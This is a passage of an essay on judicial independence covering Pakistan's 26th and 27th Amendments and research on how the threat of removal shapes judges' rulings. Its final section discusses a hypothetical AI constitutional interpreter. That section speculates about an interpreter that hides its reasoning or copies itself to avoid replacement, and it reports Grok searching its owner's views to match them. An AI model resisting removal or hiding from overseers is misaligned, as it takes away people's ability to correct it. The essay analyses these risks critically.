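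The 2007 judgment faced a serious test in May 2019, when Prime Minister Imran Khan's government filed a reference against Justice Qazi Faez Isa of the Supreme Court. The government alleged that he had acquired three London properties in the names of his wife and children and left them out of his wealth returns. Isa denied wrongdoing. Arab News reported that many people saw the case as a contest pitting the judiciary against the government and army.

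Isa, like Chaudhry, petitioned his own court. On 19 June 2020, after more than six months of hearings, a full court of ten judges declared the reference "of no legal effect whatsoever" and ended the council's proceedings, as Hasnaat Malik reported in *SC quashes presidential reference against Justice Isa* (2020). Dawn's *SC throws out presidential reference against Justice Qazi Faez Isa* (2020) gives the majority as nine to one. The exception, Yahya Afridi, held that the court could not hear Isa's petition, according to The High Asia Herald's *SC quashes reference against Justice Isa*.

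In their detailed reasons, quoted in 24 News HD's *SC issues detailed verdict in Qazi Faez Isa case*, the judges were more careful about motive than Ramday had been in Chaudhry's case. They did not find that anyone had acted out of malice, partly because Isa's wife and children did own property in London. But they found so many illegalities in how the government had prepared the reference that they treated it as "mala fide in law", or legally in bad faith. This makes the 2007 precedent easier to use, because a judge can defeat a reference by showing that the government broke the rules in preparing it, without having to prove that it wanted revenge.

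The majority also tried to avoid repeating what the court had done in 2007, when it left the charges untried. It told the tax authority to investigate Isa's family, and the findings could have led to a new misconduct case, according to Sohail Khan's *Justice Isa case* (2020). But the tax authority was part of the government that had accused him. Isa asked for a review, and in April 2021 a majority of the judges withdrew the order. He became chief justice in 2023.

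### The 26th Amendment: choosing the judges

Isa was due to retire in October 2024, and under the seniority rule Mansoor Ali Shah would have succeeded him. The government, now led by Nawaz Sharif's brother Shehbaz, had been losing cases to Imran Khan's party, which was in opposition again. *The Story of the 26th Amendment* (Tripathi and Kumar, 2024) reports that experts saw those rulings as the reason for the amendment.

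Parliament passed the 26th Amendment in an overnight session that ended on 21 October, days before Isa retired. The text had become public only minutes before the government introduced it, and some members said they had been coerced into supporting it. The amendment changed the Supreme Court in four main ways.

It first ended automatic promotion to chief justice. A parliamentary committee now picks the chief justice from the three most senior judges. The committee has eight members from the National Assembly and four from the Senate. It meets in private, and the constitution sets no criteria for its choice.

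Second, the chief justice serves for three years and then must retire, even if younger than 65. This is the easiest change to defend, because it stops one judge from dominating the court for as long as Chaudhry did. Under this rule, his term would have ended in June 2008, while he was deposed. The change also lets politicians choose a chief justice more often.

The third change was to the Judicial Commission, which selects senior judges. Before the amendment, six of its nine members were judges. The amendment removed one judge and added four members of parliament and a woman or non-Muslim nominated by the speaker of the National Assembly, leaving five judges among thirteen members. The other eight do not all belong to one party, but they can outvote the judges if they agree.

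Finally, the amendment created constitutional benches inside the Supreme Court and let the reconstituted commission, on which judges were a minority, choose their members. The commission could therefore decide which judges heard the cases that mattered most to the government.

The amendment also cut back the suo motu power, which the International Commission of Jurists had wanted the court to use more sparingly. The prime minister called the amendment a victory for the supremacy of parliament. Within days the new committee passed over Shah and chose Afridi, the judge who had thought the court could not hear Isa's petition. That one vote, four years earlier, is weak evidence of how Afridi would run the court. But the government had kept the expected chief justice out of office without accusing him of anything, so he could not demand a hearing to contest the charges.

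### The 27th Amendment: moving the cases

A year later, Parliament took less than a week to pass the 27th Amendment, and Zardari, president for a second time, signed it on 13 November 2025. The amendment turned the constitutional benches into a separate Federal Constitutional Court. The new court hears disputes between governments, public-interest cases about fundamental rights, and appeals that raise constitutional questions. Its rulings on the law bind every other court, including the Supreme Court, which now mostly handles ordinary civil and criminal appeals.

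On the prime minister's advice, the president appointed the new court's first chief justice, Aminuddin Khan, and then, after consulting him, its first group of judges. The president could also decide how many judges there would be. The Judicial Commission chooses later judges, and a parliamentary committee chooses later chief justices. But the first appointees also influence those choices, because the court's two most senior judges sit on the commission. The first appointees serve until 68, three years past the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, according to ConstitutionNet's *Shifting the Scales*.

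Pending constitutional cases also moved to the new court. Lawyers had challenged the 26th Amendment soon after parliament passed it, and any challenges still undecided would now go before judges the government had picked. In 2010 the Supreme Court had made parliament revise an amendment on appointments by threatening to strike it down, but it could no longer rule on this one.

The table compares the rules before and after the two amendments.

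| Rule | Before October 2024 | After the 26th | After the 27th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief justice of the Supreme Court | Most senior judge | Parliamentary committee picks from the top three | Same |
| Judges on the appointments commission | 6 of 9 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13, including at least two from the new court |
| Who hears constitutional cases | Supreme Court | Benches picked by the commission | Federal Constitutional Court |
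| Transfer of a High Court judge | Needs the judge's consent | Needs the judge's consent | No consent needed |

The change in the last row is the closest either amendment comes to the old method of removal. The commission can now recommend moving a judge to another province's High Court without giving a reason. A judge who refuses faces the Supreme Judicial Council and, the International Commission of Jurists explains, cannot sit until the council has decided whether the refusal was misconduct. In 2007 all thirteen judges ruled that neither the president nor the council could suspend a judge. Parliament has now written a suspension into the constitution for judges who refuse a transfer.

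Shah and another Supreme Court judge, Athar Minallah, resigned in protest on the day the amendment became law. Shah called it a "political device to weaken and control the judiciary", as quoted by the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute (2025). Their sacrifice drew attention abroad, but it also took two of the amendment's critics off the bench.

The amendment benefited Zardari himself by giving presidents lifelong immunity from criminal proceedings, except while they hold another public office after leaving the presidency. Thirteen years earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a prime minister for refusing to help reopen a case against Zardari.

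### "Judicial capture" and the government's reply

In November 2026 the International Commission of Jurists published *Judicial Capture*, its assessment of the two amendments. The Commission found that Pakistan's highest courts no longer had the guarantees of independence that international law requires and had stopped acting as a check on the government or parliament. It contrasted this damage with Musharraf's methods, since it came through constitutional amendments rather than "the overt removal of judges" (quoted in The Express Tribune, *ICJ report deplores judicial independence in Pakistan*, 2026).

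The International Commission of Jurists campaigns for judicial independence, so its verdict is unsurprising, but it had also criticised Chaudhry's court in 2013. In its *New report finds effective "judicial capture" in Pakistan* (2026), its secretary-general, Santiago Canton, concedes that before 2024 appointments had lacked transparency and the courts had at times overreached. He says the government used "people's legitimate frustration" with the courts as a pretext. Much of the commission's case rests on rules that anyone can read in the constitution. It would take a study of the new judges' rulings to establish whether they actually favour the government.

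The report lists the government's reasons for the amendments, which Pakistan Link's *ICJ Report Sees 'Judicial Capture' in Pakistan* (2026) reproduces. The amendments were meant to stop judicial overreach, reduce the backlog, take politics out of the court's special jurisdiction and give parliament the say over appointments that legislatures have elsewhere. The last reason has some force, since many democracies have separate constitutional courts and politicians often choose the judges. In Germany, though, electing a judge takes a two-thirds majority, which usually means that the government needs opposition votes. In Pakistan, the prime minister chose the chief justice and then had only to consult him about the other judges.

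A week after the report came out, the law minister, Azam Nazeer Tarar, defended the new court at a ceremony for its first anniversary. He said that bar associations had long asked for it, that the Supreme Court had misused its powers, and that ordinary people's cases were finally being heard. He questioned whether setting food prices was really a court's job, and added that judges, including those of the Supreme Court, had accepted the changes. *Law minister defends creation of FCC* (Hasnaat Malik, 2026) reports that only two Supreme Court judges attended. Even Bilawal Bhutto-Zardari, the president's son and an ally who had welcomed the 26th Amendment, was by then raising questions about the court.

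The court's record on delay is weak so far. Radio Pakistan's *Federal Constitutional Court completes first year* (2026) reports that the court decided 8,735 cases in its first year and received 6,657 new ones. However, Hasnaat Malik's *FCC fails to reduce top courts' combined pendency* (2026) reports that in September, after ten months, the court had 23,340 cases pending, more than the 22,183 it had inherited. These figures are hard to reconcile unless further cases arrived by transfer or the court cleared a great many in the autumn. The combined backlog of the two top courts was still about 56,000, almost unchanged, although lawyers said that spending had roughly doubled.

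The new court also had only seven judges in September, with six places vacant. Leaving them empty is hard to reconcile with the government's concern about delay. By filling them, the commission can nearly double the size of the court without removing anyone.

### Why nobody marched

In November 2007 Musharraf had to remove thirteen Supreme Court judges to get a different bench for the case on his re-election. The 27th Amendment gave the government a different bench for every constitutional case without requiring it to dismiss any Supreme Court judges. Security of tenure protected the judges' jobs but could not stop parliament from moving their cases elsewhere.

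This method also gave lawyers much less to organise around than Musharraf's treatment of Chaudhry had. The profession had changed too, splitting after 2009 over Chaudhry's purge of judges and his control of appointments. One side, the Independent Group led by Asma Jahangir, demanded that judges be held accountable. At the anniversary ceremony, its current leader, Ahsan Bhoon, assured parliament that lawyers supported its power to legislate. Chaudhry's critics had good reasons to complain, but their complaints later helped a government that wanted weaker courts.

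The army probably mattered as well. Qazi attributes the Supreme Court's earlier success in resisting governments partly to the gap in power between civilian politicians and the generals. In 2025 the politicians and the generals had a common interest, because the amendment that created the new court also put the army chief in command of all the armed forces and gave him, as a field marshal, lifelong immunity from prosecution.

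The 2007 and 2020 judgments still offer some protection to a judge accused by a president. But both depended on the Supreme Court's power to hear public-interest petitions about fundamental rights. A chief justice in Chaudhry's position today would have to take such a petition to the Federal Constitutional Court.

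## How the threat of removal changes rulings

When Sri Lanka's parliament removed Bandaranayake in January 2013, her ten colleagues went on deciding cases. Each of them now knew that ruling against the government could lead to their own removal. A judge in that position may start ruling for the government without being asked. This anticipatory compliance can change far more rulings than the removal itself.

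Counting removals does not capture how the threat of removal affects rulings. If a government removes one judge and frightens ten others, the count includes only the one removed. If the threat is credible enough to make every judge comply, the government never has to carry it out and the count is zero. DPLF's *Mass Removal of Justice Operators* makes the related point that purges in Latin America damage the independence of the whole justice system, while the region's human rights standards mostly treat security of tenure as a right of the individual judge.

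Anticipatory compliance is hard to study because a ruling for the government looks the same whether the judge agreed with the government or feared it. So researchers have looked for moments when the danger to judges changed and checked whether their votes changed too.

### Argentina: judges who turned on weak governments

The best-known study of this kind is political scientist Gretchen Helmke's *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (2002). Argentina's constitution gave Supreme Court judges tenure for life, but after the Perón era they served 5.6 years on average, compared with 16.3 in the United States. The military replaced the whole court after its 1976 coup, and the elected president Raúl Alfonsín replaced it again in 1983. Helmke argues that judges therefore had most to fear from the next government, since the current one had usually appointed them.

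Suppose the government will keep power with probability *p*. A judge who always rules for the government is safe if it survives, but faces a possibly hostile successor with probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is close to 1, loyalty carries almost no risk. As *p* falls, the judge has more reason to rule against the government, especially in the cases its opponents care about most. Helmke calls this strategic defection. It should not happen if the likely successor's policies are similar to the government's.

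Helmke tested the theory on 7,562 votes by individual judges in 932 cases between 1976 and 1995. In each case the state was a party or someone had challenged a decree of the sitting government. The table gives the share of votes against the government.

| Government | Earlier years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Military, 1976–83 | 36% (to 1980) | 48%, then 46% |
| Alfonsín, 1983–89 | 37% | 47% |
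| Carlos Menem's first term, 1989–95 | Up to 40% (in 1993) | About 25% |

The military and Alfonsín were visibly losing power in their last two years, while Menem was popular and heading for re-election. The comparison suggests that judges do not turn against every government towards the end of its term. But Menem had appointed six of the nine judges, and Helmke concedes that their support for him may have been sincere.

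The change under the military was greatest in the cases that mattered most. In challenges to the regime's own decrees, a judge was 56 percentage points more likely to vote against the government in its last two years than before. In cases about prisoners whom the military had detained or made disappear, none of the 11 votes in 1981 went against the government, but 69 per cent of the 39 votes in 1982 did. These numbers are small, but such cases had been reaching the court since 1976, so a sudden rise in illegal detentions cannot easily explain the change.

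Four judges served both before and during the military's decline, and they also became 41 points more likely to vote against its decrees, so new appointments do not explain the change either.

The evidence from Alfonsín's presidency is weaker. When Helmke controls separately for each type of case, the effect of the last two years shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. It becomes significant again, at about six points, when she uses a single variable for all the types of case that the government tended to lose. Votes against Alfonsín's decrees had already reached 58 per cent in 1986, before the midterm election that Helmke treats as the earliest sign of his decline.

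Judges in the military years may have been trying to please the next government, as Helmke thinks, or they may have stopped fearing the generals and begun voting as they had always wanted to. Both motives would produce the same figures. In either case, the judges had ruled for the military more often than they would have if their jobs had been safe.

Alfonsín replaced the military's judges even though they had changed sides. Three of Alfonsín's five judges kept their seats under Menem, but Menem had enlarged the court from five to nine and could get a majority without them.

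### Why a weak government may attack

Helmke's theory fits Pakistan in July 2007 fairly well, because four months of protest had weakened Musharraf before thirteen judges unanimously ruled Chaudhry's suspension illegal. It fits Sri Lanka badly, because judges there ruled for Bandaranayake when Rajapaksa's government looked likely to last. Argentina later provided another counterexample. *Overruling the Executive*, which draws on 125 interviews with members of the country's elite, describes how the Supreme Court blocked President Cristina Kirchner's attempts to weaken free expression and judicial independence. Some judges will therefore rule against a government despite a real risk to their careers.

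The theory also does not explain why some governments threaten judges and others do not. Political scientists have usually answered that leaders who might lose the next election protect the courts because they may soon need a fair judge themselves, while dominant leaders bring the courts under control. Peter VonDoepp and Rachel Ellett tested such ideas in five Commonwealth African countries. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's summary of their 2011 article, they examined why governments there interfered heavily with some judiciaries and not others, and argued that the standard account needs reworking.

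The two main cases partly support that doubt. Rajapaksa was dominant when he attacked the court, as the standard account predicts, but Musharraf did so because he was vulnerable and needed the court's approval to stay in office. Helmke's findings suggest why other vulnerable governments might do the same. A weakening government loses its judges' loyalty just when it most needs favourable rulings, so it has a strong reason to replace them while it still can.

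### Reform as a threat in Latin America

Governments can also threaten judges by proposing to change the court. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán (2026) argue in *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America* that a bill to curb a court may bring cautious judges into line even if it never passes. They rely on earlier research about the United States, where members of Congress often introduce such bills but rarely pass them. They add that the effect tends to fade once the ruling party loses popular support.

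They used their own data on 3,994 judges of supreme and constitutional courts from 1900 to 2021 to estimate each judge's chance of leaving office in a given year.

| Constitutional change that year | Chance that a judge leaves |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Reform that strengthens the court | 21% |
| Reform that weakens the court | 28% |

On a court of nine, that means one or two departures in an ordinary year and two or three in a year when a reform weakens the court. The middle row is surprising. Giving a court more power makes it more valuable to control, and rewriting the rules gives politicians a chance to replace the judges too. The Dominican Republic's 1963 constitution promised judges security of tenure, but only after the national assembly had purged the sitting judges. Of the 54 strengthening reforms in the data, 19 also contained measures that weakened the court.

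Not all of these departures were forced. Many judges left because their terms had ended, since only about a quarter of the region's constitutions have given judges life tenure, and others died or retired. Some resigned in protest, as Justice Jorge Bacqué did when Menem enlarged Argentina's court in 1990, and as Shah and Minallah did in Pakistan in 2025. Such resignations can make a court more compliant even if no remaining judge changes their mind, because those who leave are often the judges most willing to rule against the government.

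Timing also complicates the link between constitutional change and judicial turnover, because judges were more likely to leave after a military takeover or the arrival of a new administration, when constitutions also tend to change. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán control for both. Their earlier paper, *Judicial Instability and Endogenous Constitutional Change* (2014), used a two-stage model to allow for hidden causes that might produce both a new constitution and a new court, and they report that constitutional change still had a significant effect on turnover. But neither paper measures how judges ruled, so the argument that an unpassed bill changes rulings relies on evidence from other researchers.

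Purges may also lead to more purges. *The Legacies of Judicial Instability in Latin America* develops this idea into a theory of "serial replacement". The theory fits Argentina, where each new government inherited judges chosen by its opponents and could follow its predecessor's example. A judge on such a court has good reason to think about the next government as well as the current one.

### Pakistan's 2010 reform: separating cause from coincidence

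A reform in Pakistan offers a stronger test of cause and effect, though it concerns how judges are appointed rather than removed. In 2010 the country replaced presidential appointment of High Court judges with selection mainly by other judges. *The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges* (Mehmood, 2022) used court records read and coded by lawyers in Pakistan to study whether judges chosen under the new system ruled differently. It found that rulings in the government's favour became less common and that the quality of decisions improved.

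Comparing rulings before and after 2010 would not be enough to show that the reform made the courts bolder. Musharraf had resigned, Chaudhry had returned, and the Supreme Court had just removed more than a hundred judges. Any of these events could have had the same effect.

Mehmood solved this by using the mandatory retirement age. The reform let sitting judges stay until they had to retire, so judges chosen by other judges replaced presidential appointees sooner on courts whose members were older. The judges' birth dates had nothing to do with the politics of 2010, and national events such as Chaudhry's return affected courts with older and younger judges alike. If rulings for the government fell more where judges retired sooner, the new method of appointment is the most likely reason.

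The method assumes that retirements affected rulings only by changing how judges were chosen, which may not be quite true. A retirement also replaces an experienced judge with a newcomer, and a judge close to retirement might favour a government that could offer them a job afterwards. Hashimoto, Park and Wu, in *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"*, reran Mehmood's analysis in different software and found no serious errors. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but rerunning the analysis cannot test the assumption.

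The phrase "presidential appointment" also needs care, because presidents were already supposed to follow the chief justice's recommendations, though Musharraf could get around that requirement with a cooperative chief justice such as Dogar. The study may therefore partly measure the effect of a president and a friendly chief justice choosing judges together, which makes it more relevant to the capture of a chief justice's office.

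People who would never meet a Supreme Court judge could lose property because of how the president chose judges. *The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges* estimates that the old system led the government to seize extra land worth 0.14 per cent of GDP every year.

Mehmood's results do not show whether the earlier judges favoured the government out of gratitude, agreement or fear. They still matter for removals, because a government that forces out a judge often chooses the replacement. It can then benefit from both the new judge's rulings and the caution of the judges who remain. The 26th Amendment of 2024 left judges in a minority on the commission that makes these appointments, so researchers may eventually use the same method to study a change in the opposite direction.

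None of these studies isolates the effect of removing a chief justice. Helmke counts a chief justice's vote like any other, and the reform Mehmood studied concerned the High Courts. The effect could well be larger than that of removing an ordinary judge, because a new chief justice may also choose which judges sit on each panel. Researchers who study individual votes could miss the results of that choice or attribute them to judges' fear of removal.

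### How common purges are

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, has the broadest data on judicial purges, meaning the arbitrary removal of judges. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically rate each of its indicators for a country, and the latest data cover 179 countries in 2025. Using several experts reduces the influence of any one person's opinion, but the scores are still judgements, not counts of dismissed judges.

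*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that V-Dem's wider index of the rule of law worsened substantially in 22 countries between 2015 and 2025 and improved in seven. In the 1990s, many more countries improved than declined. A country's score can fall for reasons unrelated to the removal of judges, so this does not mean that all 22 governments purged their courts.

*The Global Assault on the Judiciary* (Haggard and Tiede, 2024) examined 98 countries over 31 years and found that attacks on courts were increasing, and were most likely under populist leaders and where legislatures and other checks on the government were already weak. The attacks it counted include cutting courts' budgets and narrowing their powers, as well as removing judges. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Political Persecution of Judges and Lawyers Is a Global Problem*, the campaign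 group Freedom House found that at least 78 of 112 countries had detained, prosecuted or imprisoned judges, prosecutors or lawyers for political reasons between 2014 and 2024. Most of the victims seem to have been lawyers, but a judge who sees a government jail lawyers may reasonably wonder whether judges will be next.

Even a perfect count of purges would be a poor guide to how free judges feel, because a country where judges never defy the government could score as well as one where the government never punishes them. V-Dem's separate measure of high court independence is more useful here because it concerns how judges decide cases, though the experts who score it still have to guess at judges' motives. *When Do Courts Resist?* points out that V-Dem has good indicators of attacks on courts, but that courts' resistance to those attacks is harder to measure. Purge scores can also miss a redesign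 of the courts that dismisses no judges, such as Pakistan's 27th Amendment.

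## How a power to replace an AI interpreter could be used against its rulings

Pakistan's 27th Amendment dismissed no judges, but its text was public. A government could leave even less trace if an AI system interpreted the constitution instead of a court. Anyone who gave an AI system that job would want a way to replace it if it misread the constitution. But a government could use the same power to replace a system that had read the constitution correctly.

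### The proposal and its sources

Under the proposal, an AI interpreter would have authority to say what a founding text, such as a constitution or charter, means in disputed cases. If the interpreter became unfaithful to the text, a separate body of people could replace it by installing a different system, retraining the existing one, or changing its instructions. No country is known to have done this, so any account of how it could go wrong has to draw on cases involving human judges and on how current AI systems behave.

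The most ambitious source is *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which the research group Forethought dates to October 2022. It argues that AI able to do any intellectual work people can do would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years. Such an institution would need an interpreter, because cases would arise that the drafters of its founding text had not imagined.

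In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) consider using a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as the "ultimate decider" of constitutional questions, but doubt this would remove human judgment from hard cases. According to *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky has given whole case files to the language model Claude and asked it to write the court's opinion. Judges have been more cautious. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how the American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", but Newsom still decided the case with human colleagues.

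An AI interpreter would be made replaceable because it may be wrong. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes an entrenched constitution for AI agents that run buildings, with separate software to enforce it, and concedes that a constitution enforced by a fallible checker inherits the checker's mistakes. Similarly, Anthropic asks its model Claude, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), to give priority to not undermining human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A model that interpreted a country's constitution could have the same faults and do more harm.

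### The same steps against a machine

Suppose a charter limits presidents to two terms, and the AI interpreter rules that the current president has already served both. The president's party controls the body that can replace the interpreter. The party could follow the steps that governments have used against judges.

| Step | Example with judges | Version with an AI interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Find a charge | Bandaranayake's bank accounts | A report of technical faults |
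| Stop the work | Chaudhry's suspension in March 2007 | Suspension pending an audit |
| Choose the investigator | Salleh's tribunal | An auditor whom the accuser picks |
| Fill the gap | The Dogar court | An interim model |
| Move the cases | Pakistan's Federal Constitutional Court | A second system for disputed questions |

The fault report could be accurate and never mention the ruling on term limits. Engineers can find errors in any large AI system, just as investigators can find mistakes in many officials' asset declarations, and the party could choose when to look for them.

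Suspending the interpreter during an audit would sometimes be prudent. But if the audit lasted until the election, the party would never need a finding against the interpreter, just as Nepal's governing parties would not have needed one against Karki if her suspension had lasted five more weeks. The auditor would also have a lot of discretion in choosing the test cases and deciding which answers are correct, and a firm that hoped for the government's next contract would have a reason to make choices that suited the government.

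Compared with the human cases, a government would gain most in choosing the interim model. Musharraf could only predict how Dogar would rule, whereas the party could run the term-limit case privately on twenty candidate models and appoint one that gave the answer it wanted. It could then describe the choice as a routine comparison of products.

The party could also leave the interpreter in place and reclassify eligibility for office as an administrative matter, which a different system would decide. The interpreter would keep its title but no longer rule on the questions that worried those in power.

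An AI interpreter would also be a more valuable target than a chief justice, who has only one vote. If a single system decides every case, replacing it changes every vote at once. But restoring it would be easier than restoring a judge. Software does not reach retirement age, and if someone had kept an exact copy, it could resume work years later. Decisions made in the meantime might still stand, as they did for people who lost cases under Peiris.

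### Replacement that nobody sees

Removing a chief justice leaves a vacancy, and usually an order that people can challenge in court. The operator of an AI interpreter could change how it ruled while keeping the same name and web page. The operator could retrain it or edit its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

The best-documented example of an owner doing something similar is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that a change to the system prompt had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. As Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without approval. The company reversed it, but by April, Grok no longer named either man when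 asked who spread the most misinformation on X, and said the question was hard to settle. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) found the new answer in two versions of the model, even after rephrasing the question, and inferred that xAI had changed it on purpose. That is plausible, but ordinary retraining can also change answers.

The evidence from that summer is stronger. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and in July Fortune (2025) reported that its answers had moved to the right after xAI changed the system prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the New York Times then tested this by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used over time. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*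 (2025) quotes a passage reporting that, by 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left. The owner could therefore change the answers without fully controlling their direction.

Some of the changes corrected failures. In early July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, from heise online, reports that the first update after those posts moved Grok's political answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed the shift days later. An outsider who saw only the answers would have had trouble telling which changes were meant to fix a failure and which were meant to steer Grok's politics.

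Another problem that month required no order from Musk. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI then told the model to rely on its own analysis. The model's searching resembles the anticipatory compliance of judges, though nothing suggests that fear caused it.

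Grok is a commercial product with no legal authority, and Musk's company is entitled to change it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok often disagreed with Musk, for example on immigration and transgender issues. But the episodes show how quickly an owner can change a system's answers on disputed questions while its name stays the same. Journalists could trace the changes because they had the old prompts and anyone could question Grok. Retraining alters millions or billions of numbers inside a model, which nobody can read the way a reporter reads a prompt.

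### An interpreter that will not fight for its job

Chaudhry refused to resign, petitioned the Supreme Court and toured the country's bar associations. An AI interpreter built on Anthropic's principles would not resist removal in these ways, because it would be trained not to undermine the people overseeing it.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage of the constitution that allows Claude to decline part or all of a task without giving reasons, as a "transparent conscientious objector", provided it is open about not helping. An AI interpreter with that freedom could still refuse to write a ruling it considered false, much as Shah resigned from Pakistan's Supreme Court. Shah's resignation became news, but the operator might be the only one to see the AI's refusal, and could install another model before telling anyone.

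An interpreter built to defend its position against removal could be dangerous. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that many people they know worry that a model with long-term goals may conclude it has to subvert human control for the greater good. A system that hid its reasoning or copied itself elsewhere to save its rulings would be much more alarming than a judge who hires a lawyer. Outsiders would also have no good way to tell whether it was protecting the charter or itself.

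Resistance would therefore have to come from people and institutions, such as engineers who noticed an unexplained change, courts willing to hear a challenge, and parties that stood to lose from the new rulings. They would probably find it harder to gather a crowd than Pakistan's lawyers did, because changing a system prompt produces nothing like the photograph those lawyers saw of police pulling their chief justice by the hair. Lawyers might not even support the interpreter, since it would have taken over work that they and judges used to do.

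### Judging fidelity by rulings

A tribunal can try a judge for conduct unrelated to the content of rulings. In Ghana, for example, the committee examined who had paid for Torkornoo's holidays. An AI interpreter has no holidays or bank account to investigate, so its unfaithfulness would show mainly in how it rules. A body that asks whether the interpreter is faithful will soon be asking whether its rulings are right, and security of tenure is supposed to keep a judge's job from depending on the answer to that question.

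A ruling against the government is also weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the interpreter is unfaithful. Suppose also that an unfaithful interpreter would rule against the government in 40 per cent of important cases and a faithful one in 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 such interpreters, 50 would be unfaithful, and 20 of those would rule against the government in a given case. Of the 950 faithful ones, 285 would do so. The probability that an interpreter which has just ruled against the government is unfaithful is therefore

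20 / (20 + 285) ≈ 6.6%.

The adverse ruling has raised the government's suspicion that the interpreter is unfaithful from 5 per cent to about 6.6 per cent, which is hardly a reason to replace it. If each ruling counted as independent evidence, it would take eleven adverse rulings in a row to push the probability above one half. Such a run would be very rare, and any favourable ruling would lower the probability again. An unfaithful interpreter that ruled against the government 40 per cent of the time would typically need to decide about 130 cases before the probability reached one half.

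These numbers are invented, and more extreme unfaithfulness would show up sooner. If an unfaithful interpreter ruled against the government 90 per cent of the time, one adverse ruling would raise the probability of unfaithfulness to about 14 per cent. But an adverse ruling can also be evidence that the interpreter is faithful. Suppose the fear is that someone has secretly tuned it to favour the government, so that it rules against the government in only 10 per cent of cases. An adverse ruling would then lower the probability of unfaithfulness to about 1.7 per cent. A government that treats every defeat as a sign of a fault assumes that any fault would work against it.

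In some ways an AI is easier to examine than a judge. Testers can run a copy on thousands of invented cases, or swap the parties' names to see whether the result changes. Records might show that someone had tampered with its instructions, which would be much better evidence than any single ruling. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests using an AI trained on the same precedents to check whether a decision is a plausible extension of them.

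Such a check could catch a wildly implausible ruling. It would help less in the disputes that governments care about most, where two opposite rulings may both be plausible. Somebody would also still have to choose the AI that did the checking. Many test cases would not solve this either, because a model may repeat one debatable reading in all of them, whereas the 130 rulings in the example were separate pieces of evidence.

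### How much legal answers shift

The example also assumed that a faithful interpreter has settled views. Researchers have found that language models often change their legal answers for reasons unrelated to the law, so anyone looking for faults would find many to report.

An AI interpreter's answer can change even when the question stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time 500 hard questions from real cases. Even with the randomness setting at its minimum, the models sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again.

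Instructions about method can have a larger effect. Coan and Surden gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two recent United States Supreme Court cases on abortion and race in university admissions. According to the summary in Balkinization (2024), both models upheld the existing precedents when told to decide as liberal judges who think the constitution's meaning develops over time, and overruled them when told to follow originalism, which ties the text to its original meaning. Both also reversed themselves in every case when given counterarguments that a first-year law student could have made. Coan and Surden conclude that an AI cannot remove value judgments from interpretation but only shifts them, often to the person who frames the question. An operator could therefore change the outcome of a whole class of cases with one sentence that looked like neutral guidance on method.

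Small differences in wording can also change a model's judgment. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 scenarios, phrasing each question in nine ways. A model gave the same judgment across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. That figure overstates the problem, because some wordings used double negatives that also confuse people, and most of the models were small. GPT-4, the best of them, gave the same judgment on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 scenarios. Still, they warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the result rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want.

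This problem persists in newer models. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, though not the strongest now available. Each model judged 500 scenarios against a simplified version of the 57 rules OpenAI sets for its own models, first rule by rule and then as a whole set. If a model found that a scenario broke one rule, it should also have found that it broke the set.

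The two methods disagreed in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios when the set contained two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent when it contained all 57. The models were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full text. In one scenario, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when it read only that rule, but found no violation when it read the whole set.

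Many of the largest shifts involved rules of style, such as being concise, so these rates don't measure how often an AI would rule wrongly on a constitution. But founding texts also have many clauses, and it is respectable to read them either one at a time or together. Lawyers have a maxim that a text must be read as a whole. Liao and colleagues made one model more consistent by training it to judge the full set of rules as it judged single rules, and they write that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. The first method would tend to make an interpreter of a charter stricter and the second more lenient, and a government could present either as maintenance.

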